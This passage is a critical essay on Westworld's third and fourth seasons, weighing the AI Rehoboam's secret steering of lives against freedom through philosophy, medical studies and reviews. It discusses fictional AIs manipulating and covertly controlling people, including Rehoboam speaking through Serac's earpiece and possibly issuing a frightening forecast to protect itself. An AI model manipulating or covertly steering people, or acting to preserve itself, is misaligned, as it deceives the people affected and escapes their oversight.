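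This history is evidence against the idea that people must turn violent when they discover secret control. It is also some evidence that a society can survive the loss of that control, since the Stasi's interference ended in 1990 and East German society did not collapse. Far-right mobs did attack foreigners in Hoyerswerda in 1991 and in Rostock in 1992, and a defender of Serac could cite those attacks. They were part of the upheaval that followed reunification, but they were not revenge for anything in the Stasi files, and the Hoyerswerda attack happened before the files were open.

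The comparison has limits. East Germans had always known that the Stasi existed, so the files gave them details about an enemy they already knew. By 1992 the Stasi had also been defeated, and West Germany's courts, money and police were available to keep order. People in *Westworld* learn about Rehoboam while Serac is still in power. Stasi files could be painful to read, but they described the past, while Rehoboam's profiles also predict when people will die.

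### Testing for Huntington's disease

Predictive testing for Huntington's disease does give people a forecast of that kind. The disease gradually destroys a person's control of movement, thought and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and there is no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and someone who inherits the full mutation will almost certainly become ill if they live long enough. Laboratories began to offer predictions in 1986 by tracing genetic markers through families, and a direct test became available after the gene was discovered in 1993.

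Doctors worried that bad results from predictive tests for Huntington's disease would drive people to suicide. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins et al., 1992) followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme. 37 learned that their risk had gone up, and 58 that it had gone down. For the other 40 it was unchanged, because they had declined the test or it had given no clear answer. After 12 months, the people with bad news were less depressed on average than those who still did not know, and they reported greater well-being. This supports Dolores more than anything in the season does, because it suggests that uncertainty can be harder to live with than bad news.

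A study of 135 people is too small to measure rare outcomes such as suicide. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts, or Psychiatric Hospitalization after Predictive Testing for Huntington Disease* (Almqvist et al., 1999) is based on questionnaires sent to testing centres around the world and covers 4,527 people. Of these, 44 (0.97%) had what the researchers called a catastrophic event: five died by suicide, 21 attempted it and 18 were admitted to hospital for psychiatric reasons.

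All five who died already had signs of the disease, so their illness may have mattered more than the test. But the result clearly mattered for some people without symptoms. Of the 13 who had a catastrophic event within a year of testing, 11 had received bad news, although good news is at least as likely for someone with an affected parent. Almqvist and colleagues also found a higher risk among people who were unemployed or had a recent psychiatric history. Rehoboam gives its worst forecasts to people in a similar position, such as Caleb.

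Some people who learned they would not get the disease also struggled to adjust, especially if they had already made irreversible decisions because they expected to fall ill. People whose Rehoboam profiles predicted good futures might have had similar regrets.

The people in these studies had asked to know. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of those at risk have taken the test, so the most fragile may have avoided it. International guidelines recommend counselling before and after the test, encourage people to bring a companion, and let them withdraw any time before they hear the result. They also protect the result from employers and insurers. Dolores provided none of these safeguards, and releasing the profiles deprived some people of care they were already receiving, as happened at William's hospital.

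She also told everyone at once. If the survey's rates applied to 8 billion people, about 78 million would have a catastrophic event, and almost 9 million of them would die by suicide. These figures are only a rough guide. Most profiles would contain nothing as bad as Huntington's disease, which should make the true numbers lower, but the lack of choice and counselling could make them higher. The testing centres saw their 44 cases over more than a decade and had specialists available. The same rate across the whole population within a few weeks would overwhelm psychiatric services worldwide, even if more than 99% of people coped and nobody rioted.

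## What freedom means in the season, and whether Caleb's choice is free

Dolores says she is fighting for people's right to choose, but she sends them their profiles without asking whether they want them. Her idea of that right changes during the season. In "The Absence of Field", she more or less defines free will as defying Incite and Rehoboam, as TV Obsessive noted. Caleb accepts that idea and joins her, giving as his reason, "I get to decide who I wanna be" (IMDb, *The Absence of Field*).

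Defiance is a poor definition of freedom. A woman who avoids a tunnel whenever a radio station predicts she will use it is letting the station pick her route. Anyone who wanted her to take the tunnel could just predict that she would avoid it.

In the finale, Dolores tells Caleb that the people who built the park and the people who built Rehoboam both assumed that humans have no free will. She used to think so too, but now she believes that free will exists and is just very hard. Film Inquiry's *WESTWORLD (S3E8) “Crisis Theory”* calls this speech perfunctory and criticizes the series for repeating the same conversation about free will for three seasons. Dolores never explains what free will is or what makes it hard.

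### Prediction, determinism and control

The season treats predictability, determinism and control as one thing, which is part of the trouble. A person is predictable if someone with enough information can say in advance what she will do. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Control differs from both because it requires another agent, who gets a person to act as that agent intends.

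Any of these can occur without the others. A mother who sees her child fall into a pond will predictably jump in after it, but nobody forces her to. The weather may follow strict physical laws and still be impossible to forecast a month ahead. A jailer can control a prisoner without having to predict anything about him.

Being unpredictable does not make the outliers free, since Serac locks them up for it. Kindness is often easy to predict, although TV Obsessive called altruism the one thing Rehoboam could not predict and said nobody could forecast a man as kind and reckless as Caleb. If a friend has always helped people in trouble, you can be fairly sure he will help the next person, and being predictable does not make his help any less his own.

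The Escapist's *Devs and Westworld Examine Determinism, Free Will, & Tech Companies* argued that the season rejects determinism because its heroes make choices that upend the system. But those choices show only that Rehoboam did not foresee or prevent them. Caleb's revolt could have been the inevitable result of his childhood, the war and his meeting with Dolores, even if no machine had enough data to predict it.

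### Frankfurt on acting freely

Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think people can be free even if determinism is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave them one of their best-known arguments in 1969. Suppose Black wants Jones to do something and will force him to do it if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided doing it, but he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

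Two years later Frankfurt offered an account of free will. People have desires, and they also have wishes about which desires they act on. An unwilling drug addict craves the drug but wishes not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, his will is not the will he wants. A willing addict is glad of his craving, and Frankfurt held that he takes the drug freely, even though he could not have stopped himself.

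This gives Dolores's remark a sensible meaning, that free will is hard because people often can't make themselves act on the desires they approve of. But that difficulty is not Caleb's main problem, which is that no employer will give him a decent job, however much willpower he has.

Serac is like the willing addict. When Maeve calls him Rehoboam's puppet, he answers that he chooses to obey. On Frankfurt's account, he may be acting freely. The same would be true of an outlier whom Serac's staff had reconditioned to love the life they had planned for him. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result, arguing in a 1975 essay that how a person came to identify with his motives is irrelevant to whether he acts freely. Most people would find it hard to believe that this is irrelevant when someone's personality was altered in a laboratory.

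### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, another American philosopher, built an argument against compatibilism on cases of this kind. In his example, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum approves of his own motive, as Frankfurt requires, and would have acted differently if he had seen good enough reasons to. Pereboom imagined four ways in which Plum might have come to do it:

1. Neuroscientists use remote control to make him reason selfishly just before the killing.
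2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. The community that raised him trained him to reason selfishly.
4. He grew up normally in a world where determinism is true, and ordinary causes made him selfish.

Most people think Plum does not deserve blame if scientists control him remotely. Pereboom argued that no step down the list changes enough to make him blameworthy. If so, Plum does not deserve blame in the ordinary deterministic world either, and neither does anyone else.

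The philosopher Michael McKenna replied in 2008 by reversing the argument. An ordinary man does not obviously lose all responsibility if determinism is true, so if there is no important difference between the cases, the manipulated Plum does not obviously lose it either. This reply is consistent, but it means accepting that a man under remote control might deserve blame for what he does.

Other compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. The most likely one is that the scientists have a goal, so they could have adjusted Plum again if he had begun to feel sorry for Ms White, whereas ordinary causes don't adjust to keep a person on course. Pereboom answered that Plum would be just as blameless if the controlling machine had formed by accident and had no designer. That is convincing about blame, but the difference still matters to someone who wants to run his own life, because bad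 luck can end on its own, while Rehoboam corrects people who stray from its plan.

Pereboom's conclusion would also be a problem for Dolores. If determinism is true and rules out free will, destroying Rehoboam can't give anyone free will. It would only change which causes shape people's lives. Her revolution makes sense as a fight against control, whether or not determinism is true.

### The kind master

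The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom best fits her complaint. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their lives as he pleases, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do what he likes all day, but only because his master allows it. In a later book, Pettit used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do nearly anything, but the law and customs of the time allow him to stop her whenever he likes.

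Pettit called this condition domination. He thought people usually know who dominates them, but he made an exception for secret manipulation. He also thought a law can interfere with citizens without dominating them when they can challenge it and vote out the people who made it.

On this view, Rehoboam wrongs the people it favours as well as Caleb. The manager whose promotions it arranged has a good life only as long as her success suits the plan. Raising Caleb's scores or finding him a wife would not answer Dolores's complaint. The theory also explains why a government could openly use forecasts to offer people help without wronging them, if they could refuse the help and contest the results.

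Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that Pettit exaggerates how much freedom the kind master takes away. They argue that if the master really is very unlikely to interfere, his slave has lost little freedom. Their objection matters for someone whom Rehoboam would have left alone anyway, but not for Caleb. Rehoboam constantly interferes in his life, so Carter and Kramer could call him unfree too.

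Dolores also fails Pettit's test. She secretly plans for other people, including Caleb, and so dominates them even if her intentions are good.

### Nolan's "algorithmic determinism"

Nolan calls what worries him "algorithmic determinism". *Determinisim vs free will in Westworld*, in Insights magazine, reports that he said at Comic-Con in 2019 that technologists use the phrase "in kind of hushed terms, because they have already built it". The magazine defines it as an algorithm whose behaviour can be completely predicted from its input. Programmers call that a deterministic algorithm, but Nolan means something else. A pocket calculator fits the magazine's definition and doesn't control anyone, while a recommendation service that uses random numbers wouldn't fit it but could still narrow what its customers see.

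Nolan described the process in Entertainment Weekly's *Westworld showrunner*. The first two seasons were about people caught in their own habits, and the interviewer suggested that the third was about technology that predicts and shapes those habits. Nolan agreed, calling it "a feedback loop between the two". He grew up with four broadcast networks, which showed viewers things they would never have asked for. A service that offers only what people already like gives them little chance to discover anything else.

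Suppose a viewer likes crime dramas and comedies equally but watches three dramas and two comedies in her first week. The service then offers her only dramas, and she watches five a week. By the end of the third week, 13 of the 15 programmes on her record are dramas. Their share has risen from 60% to 87%, although her taste has not changed. Her taste may change later if she forgets that she enjoyed comedies.

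Nolan asked people to imagine this "Netflix effect" applied to a whole life. In Caleb's case, his record fills up with manual work and petty crime because employers and Rico offer him nothing else. But a Netflix viewer can cancel her subscription or ask a friend what to watch, and Nolan thought people weren't terrified of these services because they "really don't work" yet. He describes a growing form of influence. It becomes control when people can't get away from it, as in Caleb's world, where every employer uses the same system.

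Nolan has been less sure than Dolores about free will. Mellor (2018) reported him telling a London audience that the second season's finale started from the proposition that humans don't have it, which "felt like a bit of a science-fiction conceit". He told Entertainment Weekly that the question was now whether we had engineered free will out of the human race, or had ever had it. Engineers could take away people's freedom from control, and rebels could win it back, but if determinism rules out free will, people never had it.

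### How Dolores steers Caleb

Caleb thinks he met Dolores by chance when he found her wounded in a tunnel, but in the finale she confirms that it was no accident, according to Stamp's *Westworld episode 8 season 3 recap*. TV Obsessive wondered how she could have been there at the right moment unless Solomon had planned her route, and the season never explains it. When Caleb asks why she picked him, she asks whether he would have cared about her without "this face, or this skin". She seems to have known that her looks would help.

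Dolores also had a file on Caleb. He had trained in Park 5, a Delos park for soldiers, where his helmet recorded everything he did, much as the other parks recorded their guests. She had recruited him by showing him the secret profile Rehoboam kept on him. Doux Reviews' *Westworld: Crisis Theory* (2020) concluded that she had known how to influence him at every turn. If so, she was using a second secret profile to steer him.

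In "Passed Pawn", Dolores orders Solomon to write a strategy for a revolution with Caleb as its leader. The Ringer quotes her telling him that he has spent his life believing he was a follower. Then she says, "Take whatever it gives you, and lead." This is an odd way to make him a leader, because she is telling him to follow instructions he has not read. By the finale, strangers she hired through Rico are calling him "sir", and her virtual assistant is directing him through an earpiece, as Rehoboam directs Serac. Stamp saw the same likeness in Serac's taunt that Dolores knows who Caleb is even if Caleb does not, which suggests that a machine controls each man.

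The A.V. Club's *Westworld offers a shallow hope for the future* dismissed Caleb's choice as doing what "the nice robot lady" told him to. But Den of Geek wrote that Caleb chooses whether and how to carry out her plan, and GameSpot's *HBO Westworld Season 3 Ending* argued that she picked him because she trusted him to make the choice on his own.

Both sides are partly right, because Caleb makes two important decisions. The first is to take Solomon's strategy to Incite. Dolores tells him beforehand that he can choose whether to free everybody, but she leaves out what the strategy is likely to do. He is about to upload it when Serac's henchman attacks him. After Maeve captures him, he sees for the first time Rehoboam's forecast that the strategy would end human civilisation, and he is horrified. Whether or not the forecast is right, he should have known about it before he decided. A patient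 who signs a consent form without being told that the operation might kill him has not properly consented, even if he was free to refuse.

TV Obsessive asked what would have happened if nobody had stopped Caleb. He would have uploaded a plan he did not understand because someone he trusted had told him to, and Rehoboam had used him in much the same way when he hunted outliers. Dolores may have expected Serac to catch them both, but no scene establishes that.

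The order to erase Rehoboam is different because Caleb is no longer carrying out Solomon's strategy. Serac has already crushed the drive containing it, according to the Westworld Wiki. Caleb has also heard Serac's side. Serac's men have wiped Dolores's memory, and her last memory has transferred control of Rehoboam to Caleb, so she can't correct him if he does something she would dislike. He could keep Rehoboam running but tell it to stop steering people, publish everything it knows, or take Serac's place. Maeve, who has just taken Dolores's side, is standing beside him with a sword, but she does not threaten him or tell him what to do.

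Dolores probably expected Caleb to get rid of Rehoboam, but expecting a decision doesn't cause it. If you need a loan and ask your most generous friend, you can be nearly certain he'll agree, and he still agrees freely. TV Obsessive asked whether Caleb can have any real agency if he was bound to be her choice. He can, because she chose him for the character he already had.

Dolores's earlier influence on Caleb still makes his final order less free. She decided which facts he learned and when, and he had come to depend on her. The order is freer than anything else he does for her, but not the fresh start her speech about free will suggests.

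### Park 5

Maeve tells Caleb that Dolores picked him for his "capacity to choose", not his capacity for violence, as quoted in TVLine's *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap* (2020). The evidence for this comes from Park 5, where soldiers could practise on live targets without killing anyone who was legally a person. Nolan explained in TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ EPs on Dolores’ Finale Fate, Hale’s New Plan* that Delos needed a steadier income than tourism, and that lifelike hosts would obviously interest the military.

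In one exercise, Caleb's unit rescued a group of female hosts, including Dolores, from hosts playing the enemy. Some of the soldiers then wanted to rape the women, but Caleb talked them out of it by saying they were better than the rich men who visited the parks. The episode first shows only part of this memory, so that viewers suspect Caleb of joining in, and reveals the rest after Maeve saves him.

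Faucheux objected that Caleb's heroism rests only on his not having abused his power over the hosts, and that it is slight compared with what the hosts themselves do. Not raping someone is the least anyone could ask of him. Film Inquiry added that if Dolores simply wanted a good man, there was no point in making her reason the season's biggest mystery.

Doux Reviews defended the scene. Caleb believed that the hosts were machines and knew that nobody would punish him, but he still felt that it would be wrong. He also opposed his own comrades, which takes more courage than just refusing to take part. The scene is therefore better evidence that he suits the job Dolores has in mind than Faucheux allows. She plans to give one person control of a machine that can ruin anybody's life, so she needs someone who will not use power just because he has it.

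It is still evidence from a single night. Serac's staff later altered Caleb's personality, so Dolores had to hope that this part of him had survived. Caleb also kidnapped people for money after that night, although for some of that time drugs had convinced him he was still at war.

TV Obsessive noted that if stopping the rape shows that Caleb can choose, the season seems to imply that the other soldiers were only following their loops and could not help themselves. That would excuse the soldiers, and it would also weaken the case for freeing humanity, because most people would be like them. It makes more sense to say that all of them could choose and that Caleb chose well. The others did listen to him, which suggests that they could respond to a good reason.

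### Deciding for everyone

Even if Caleb is decent and chooses freely, the choice may not be his to make. If a prosecutor fills a jury with people sure to convict, each juror can vote freely, without bribes or threats, but the prosecutor has still fixed the verdict, and the defendant suffers. In the same way, Dolores could respect Caleb's freedom and still fix the outcome for billions of people by picking who makes the choice.

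Caleb justifies ordering Rehoboam's erasure by saying that Dolores gave him a choice and that the rest of the world deserves one too. But he has the whole machine erased without asking anyone else, and people might have wanted to keep some of its abilities, such as warning them of a war.

Caleb did not need anyone's permission to stop Rehoboam from steering people's lives. A slave owner who frees his slaves does not need a vote first, because he never had a right to own them. Likewise, a majority that felt safer with the outliers asleep in Sonora would have had no right to keep them there. Erasing Rehoboam for good is harder to defend. Someone who takes over a dam built on stolen land may owe the land to its owners, but he should warn the people downstream before he blows it up. Caleb had just seen a forecast of mass deaths. It concerned Solomon's strategy and may have been worthless, but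 he had no time to find out.

Den of Geek was content for humanity to decide its own fate at last, even if it decided badly. But humanity doesn't make decisions the way one person does. If a few reckless governments start a war, most of the people who die in it will have had no part in the decision.

The best defence of Caleb's haste is that waiting was dangerous too. Serac was wounded but alive, and anyone who seized the machine could have used it to influence a public vote on its future. Caleb might have become attached to it himself. By Pettit's standard, everyone still had a master during the minutes when Caleb controlled Rehoboam, however kind he was. He used those minutes to give up the power, but he could have ordered Rehoboam to stop steering people and lock everyone out, himself included, until people had decided what to do with it.

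## Protection or cage: how the show judges the system

Caleb has Rehoboam erased within minutes of gaining control of it, and the writers plainly take his side. The A.V. Club had already written, in its review of "The Mother of Exiles" four episodes earlier, that the storytelling made it fairly clear viewers shouldn't want Serac to win. But the writers also showed a forecast of human extinction, never disproved it, and ended the season with a city on fire.

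### Human loops

The season presents Rehoboam as a cage mainly by comparing the outside world to the park. For two seasons, viewers had watched guests abuse hosts who could not leave their loops, and now Dolores finds that humans have loops too. Nolan told Entertainment Weekly that Dolores expected the human world to be very different from hers but sees no difference. Faucheux added that both worlds offer an illusion of freedom, through the Wild West for the park's guests and meritocracy for everyone outside.

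The comparison with the hosts fits the outliers best, because Serac's staff rewrote Caleb's memory and personality much as Delos technicians rewrote the hosts'. It fits other people less well, because most of Rehoboam's subjects, unlike the hosts, keep their memories and can choose among the options it leaves them. GameSpot called their lives "scripted" and then softened this to "gently course-corrected", which is more accurate.

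The two kinds of loop also have different purposes. Delos wrote the hosts' loops to entertain paying guests, and nobody pretended that the hosts benefited. Serac says that people's loops keep them alive. The comparison with the park shows how little freedom people had under Rehoboam, but not whether the restrictions were justified. If the forecast of collapse was right, people might have been worse off without Rehoboam.

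### The voice in Serac's ear

In the finale, shortly after Serac has shown Caleb that forecast, Maeve picks up Rehoboam's voice in Serac's earpiece. According to the Westworld Wiki, she can then tell what he is about to say. He admits that Rehoboam guides him. When she starts to walk out, he stops her by producing a device that can freeze her and threatening to choose where she spends eternity. Once Caleb has taken control, Serac orders Rehoboam to call the police, gets no answer, and ends up begging it for help as if it were his brother.

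Until this scene, Serac looked like an autocrat with an unusually good adviser. Doux Reviews concluded that Rehoboam had really been in charge, exerting its power through his body, and suspected that the machine cared more about removing threats to itself than about helping anyone. The end of the episode counts against that suspicion, because Rehoboam erases itself as soon as Caleb tells it to.

If Caleb could overrule Rehoboam, Serac presumably could have too while he was in charge of it. He had the authority but let Rehoboam make the decisions, like a company chairman who signs every letter his software drafts. In one way this is worse than ordinary tyranny, since a tyrant may take pity on someone or change his mind. If Rehoboam also supplied Serac's threats to the president of Brazil, Serac wasn't deciding anything when the president pleaded with him.

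Serac's obedience also reverses what happened to the hosts. The first season borrowed the idea of a "bicameral mind" from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who proposed that ancient people heard their own thoughts as the voices of gods. The hosts become conscious when they recognise the voice in their heads as their own. Xenogothic's *Did We Ever Leave Behind The Bicameral Mind?* argued that Serac has done the opposite by installing a new god in his head. The reversal is even clearer because Rehoboam, as Doux Reviews observed, speaks to Serac in his own voice, and he still takes orders from it.

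Doux Reviews wrote that the twist "proves Dolores right" and finally settled which of the two to root for. The writers probably wanted viewers to react that way, but the twist does not refute Serac. A man who reads out a warning that a bridge has collapsed isn't wrong just because somebody else wrote it. Whether humanity would destroy itself depends on humanity, and whether survival matters more than freedom is a question of values, whoever raises it.

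The twist does weaken the evidence for the forecast. Viewers seemed to have two sources for the danger, Rehoboam and Serac, who had seen Paris destroyed and had studied the problem for most of his life. If Rehoboam writes Serac's lines, there is only one source. Rehoboam is also an expert in what persuades people. If it would have had Serac give the same speech whether or not the danger was real, the speech isn't evidence either way. Someone who thought collapse was 50% likely before hearing it should still think so afterwards.

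The same problem affects the projection that horrified Caleb. He had just tried to upload a plan to overthrow the system, so Rehoboam had an obvious use for a frightening forecast. Nobody in the episode suggests that the forecast might have been meant to scare him. The A.V. Club called the earpiece reveal "neat" but complained that nothing interesting came of it. The writers could have used it to cast doubt on the forecast.

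The earpiece makes Serac look better in one respect. He lives under the guidance he imposes on everyone else, so he is not a hypocrite and doesn't seem to enjoy power for its own sake. But he knowingly accepted that guidance, while Caleb didn't know about it and spent years wondering why no one would hire him.

### The burning city

Serac's opponents win, but the writers did not give them a happy ending. Caleb and Maeve walk out of Incite and stop on a walkway to watch the fires and listen to the sirens and explosions. According to The Spool, Maeve tells him that this is the new world and he can be whoever he wants in it. The writers could have shown freed people doing something hopeful on their first evening, such as looking for relatives in Sonora or putting out a fire.

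Several reviewers recognised the image from *Fight Club*, David Fincher's 1999 film, which ends with a couple holding hands as buildings full of credit records blow up. The hero's violent second personality planned those explosions, so the borrowed image makes liberation look a little mad, as does the music, Pink Floyd's "Brain Damage".

Bernard has concluded that Rehoboam was only delaying the collapse, and no other character gives a reason to think the forecast was mistaken. The A.V. Club took the forecast to be a feint, meant to make viewers fear for a few minutes that Dolores wanted everyone dead. This would explain why the writers lose interest in it once her motives are clear. But for viewers who took the forecast seriously, the hero may have doomed the human race, and the writers don't seem to have noticed.

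### What the makers said

Denise Thé, who wrote the finale with Nolan, plainly described the system as a cage. She told TheWrap that Dolores had fought for her own freedom, then found "humans being enslaved" and made an "incredible decision" to try to free them. In the same answer, she compared Dolores to a child who rebels against a parent, grows up and ends up looking after them. People who look after ageing parents often have to make decisions for them, so even this account of liberation includes some protection.

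In the same interview, Nolan said he hoped viewers would find Dolores's choice "unexpected and beautiful", and described it as forgiving humanity and trying to free it. He also said the writers had wanted to keep the audience unsure whether she was a hero or a villain.

He was more even-handed about real technology when he spoke to Entertainment Weekly before the season began. "We're clearly on a very dangerous path," he said, because a small elite owns technologies that shape people's politics, friendships and work. But he accepted that life is messy and that many of these technologies are meant to "chart a course through the chaos", which he called "obviously a good thing in many ways" but found a little frightening.

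The interviewer brought up the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners, in which an automated system forced the planes down while the pilots struggled to override it. Nolan called this a pretty appropriate metaphor for the present. The comparison suggests a more moderate view than Thé's. Airliners fly on autopilot much of the time, and few passengers would want to get rid of it. Those two flights crashed because the system was acting on bad data and the pilots could not regain control in time.

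By this standard, Rehoboam's main fault is that the people it steers can't override it and don't know they need to. A machine that planned people's lives but let them refuse the plan might protect them without caging them. Nolan's interview allows for such a machine, but the finale does not, because its characters either obey Rehoboam or destroy it.

Andrew Gruttadaro, in The Ringer (2020), thought the series' core ideal was that people are inherently good and can improve, but society's systems prevent them from doing so. If so, Serac's claim that humanity left alone will destroy itself is false. Caleb, played by Aaron Paul, is the writers' best evidence for this ideal. Nolan said that humanity hadn't yet had a chance to show its best side in the series, and that he wanted Paul to play someone who would stick up for it.

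Faucheux observed that people in the series almost never treat each other well. Two Delos technicians who are supposed to be friends still trade insults after Maeve has held them both captive, and the families of William, Caleb and Liam have all broken down. Faucheux blames the demands of capitalism, which fits Gruttadaro's reading. But Caleb erases only Rehoboam. Delos stays in business, and in a scene after the credits the Hale copy is using one of its laboratories to make an army of hosts. If the system that brings out the worst in people is bigger than Rehoboam, erasing Rehoboam will not suddenly make them good.

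### What critics made of it

"Crisis Theory" is the worst-reviewed episode of *Westworld* on Rotten Tomatoes, where nine of 20 critics (45%) recommended it. Their average score was 6.4 out of 10, which suggests most found it mediocre and few hated it. About 888,000 people in the United States watched the first broadcast.

Nussbaum's objection is the most serious because it concerns the choice between protection and freedom. Her essay, *Deus Ex*, shares its title with a computer game from 2000, and she called Caleb's decision little more than a variant on the one that ends the game. The player can put a secret society in charge of the world, merge with an AI that will govern humanity, or destroy the global communications network, which frees everybody but starts a new dark age. Serac's rule resembles the first option, and Caleb's decision resembles the third. Nussbaum thought the game had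 earned its ending because its hero had been through so much to get there. She found Caleb's choice "weightless" and wrote that safety and freedom felt "equally meaningless" because the season had done so little to make its world convincing.

She is right about safety in particular. The season introduces nobody whose life Rehoboam saved or made happier. Solomon says hunger and crime fell, but viewers never meet a person who would have starved, so they have nobody to worry about when the machine is gone. The season's case for freedom is not much stronger, since most of what people do with it on screen is fight and set fire to things. She also complained that the writers never show why Dolores, who used to care about humans only as a threat, comes to want to save them. Dolores is the character who makes the case against the cage, and her change of heart happens mostly off screen.

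The A.V. Club's reviewer argued in "Westworld offers a shallow hope for the future" that the season spends eight episodes reaching the most obvious conclusion possible, that people and robots should be able to choose their own fates "even if that means risking everything". The reviewer pointed out that the first two seasons and a century of science fiction had already reached it.

The first half of that conclusion may be obvious, but the second isn't. "Everything" includes the lives of people who would rather not take the risk, and many thoughtful people would accept a lot of secret steering to avoid a one-in-three chance of extinction. The writers chose a contentious answer and presented it as if nobody decent could disagree. The character most likely to reject their hope spends the last scenes lying wounded on the floor, and the hope is shallow because they never defend it against him.

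Doux Reviews was kinder, calling the season possibly the most impressive so far, but thought it had too few episodes for all its characters and ideas. Faucheux needed two rewatches to appreciate the second and third seasons, and reports that a partner vowed never to watch the show again after the third. In the show's defence, Faucheux argues that the writers took a risk by leaving the beautiful park, and that they built a "subtle dystopia" outside it when a gleaming corporate utopia would have been easier. On this view, the city's mercenary police are a deliberate part of that dystopia.

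That is a good defence of the setting, but it helps the argument less, because Faucheux also finds Serac's backstory so absurd that it is hard to believe in him as a person. A drama about protection and freedom needs a character who makes protection sound attractive. Vincent Cassel does his best, but the writers make that difficult by giving Serac a speech about Paris, a prison full of sleeping people and finally an earpiece.

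### What season four adds

The fourth season, broadcast from June to August 2022, opens seven years after Caleb's command. He has a young daughter, Frankie, and is married to Uwade, the nurse who treated him after he was wounded. He had been on a mission to destroy the last copy of Rehoboam, which had survived the erasure in "Crisis Theory". The Hale copy is secretly replacing American officials with hosts. Meinecke's *Review of Westworld, season 4* describes her as radicalised by the loss of her family.

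Hale breeds flies that carry a parasite, and people infected with it obey sounds that she transmits. When the story jumps forward 23 years, she has brought humanity under her control, and towers broadcast her commands to whole cities. Hosts visit these cities much as human guests once visited Westworld, and Hale torments people when she is bored.

Christina, who looks exactly like Dolores, writes storylines for what she believes are video-game characters, but the storylines turn out to be the lives of everyone in New York. She is really Dolores, without a body or her old memories. After exposing Rehoboam's secret scripts for people's lives, Dolores has been writing such scripts herself without knowing it.

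Hale's system controls people more completely than Rehoboam did. Rehoboam kept employers from hiring Caleb, but he could still decide what to do with his evening, while New Yorkers who hear Hale's tone can't choose what they do. Hale also doesn't claim to be protecting the people she controls, whereas Serac at least wanted them to survive. Some people still break free of her conditioning. She calls them outliers, as Serac did, and sends hosts to kill them. She also makes at least 279 host copies of Caleb, one after another, to find out how he resisted her.

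The end comes when the human William, whom Hale has kept prisoner, persuades his own host copy that humans are fundamentally destructive. The copy kills him, then reprograms the main tower to make humans and hosts kill each other. Frankie escapes, but Dolores says of humans that "ultimately their kind will go extinct", in a passage quoted by Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 4 Ending Explained*. Inverse's *Westworld Season 4 ending explained* reports that Lisa Joy wanted viewers to take this literally.

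### Was Rehoboam right?

Rehoboam's forecast of human extinction doesn't match later events in detail, although humanity's near-extinction about 30 years after Caleb switched the machine off looks like a vindication. According to reviewers' accounts of "Crisis Theory", the forecast put the first mass deaths within a decade and the end of humanity at least 48 years away. Seven years after the shutdown, the United States still has a working government for Hale to infiltrate, and Delos is opening a new theme park. The end then arrives almost two decades too early. The forecast also assumed that Caleb would carry out Solomon's strategy, which he never did.

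The cause does not match the prediction either, because in season four a machine makes people destroy each other. If an inspector warns that a house will burn down because of its wiring, and an arsonist then sets fire to it, the fire does not show that the inspector was right about the wiring. Meinecke compares the ending to *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", in which a war between artificial workers and their makers also dooms both.

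William's theory of human nature is much the same as Serac's. It is a self-fulfilling prediction, since it comes true only because his copy acts on it. Someone who saw only the bodies in the streets might take them as evidence that William was right about people.

A better argument for Rehoboam is that it might have stopped Hale from replacing a senator and later infecting a generation. The system had been flagging hosts as anomalies throughout season three, and Serac had already caught her once. This would justify a system that looked for hosts, but it gives no reason to advise Caleb against marriage. Serac's own men also turned Hale against humanity by killing the people she loved, so the system helped create the enemy it might have stopped.

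The seven years before Hale's takeover are the series' only evidence of how people manage without Rehoboam, and they support Dolores's side. People had gone back to work, and Caleb, whose profile was marked "Marriage not recommended", had married. The evidence is thin, though, because the season skips most of those years and at least one copy of Rehoboam survived into that period.

### Bernard and Dolores take over the planning

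Bernard spends the years between the seasons in the Sublime, running simulations of the future. Akecheta, a host who lives there, tells him that all but one of the possible paths lead to the world's destruction. Bernard later admits to Maeve that this world can't be saved and that the only hope is for the next one. His forecasts depend less on Serac than Solomon's did, but they don't confirm Serac's claim, because they start from a world in which Hale is already building her army.

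Bernard's actions raise a question about the show's own judgement. He knows what will happen and tells people only what they need to hear. He leads Frankie's rebels into a fight he expects them to lose, and he hides a gun where he knows Hale will need it after his death. Serac did similar things on a far larger scale, and the writers made him a villain. Bernard doesn't imprison anybody or alter their memories, which is an important difference. But if secretly predicting and steering people's lives were enough to make a cage, Bernard would be building one too, and the series treats him as a wise man making a sacrifice.

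Dolores goes further at the end of season four, when she enters the Sublime, recreates Westworld there and announces one last game to find out whether any intelligent life deserves to continue. In TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Co-Creator Lisa Joy on Dolores’ Final Game, Hopes for Season 5*, Joy said that Dolores, after being at the mercy of everyone else's stories, would finally tell her own. Joy told TheWrap that it matters who the storyteller is, and that Dolores had perhaps seen enough of human nature to design a game that might lead to some hope.

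The series therefore ends with hope depending on one mind that designs a world for others and watches how they behave in it. Dolores has suffered in such a world, which may make her a kinder designer than Serac or Hale. By Pettit's standard, though, her players would still have a master. Season three's objection to Rehoboam was that nobody should plan other people's lives, but by the end of season four the objection is only that the wrong people are planning them.

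### The missing fifth season

Joy and Nolan planned to end the series with a fifth season set in Dolores's new Westworld, and Joy said they had known the ending since they wrote the pilot. That season might have settled whether people, or at least copies of their minds, can live together without being controlled or killing one another. According to The A.V. Club's *Westworld unloads an ambitious season 4 finale*, the last episode left open whether cruelty was built into humans and hosts alike.

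HBO cancelled *Westworld* in November 2022. Boyle (2026), in *10 Years Ago Today*, attributes this to the ratings, which roughly halved with each season after the second. Fourth-season episodes drew between 312,000 and 394,000 viewers on first broadcast. Later that year, HBO removed the series from its streaming service.

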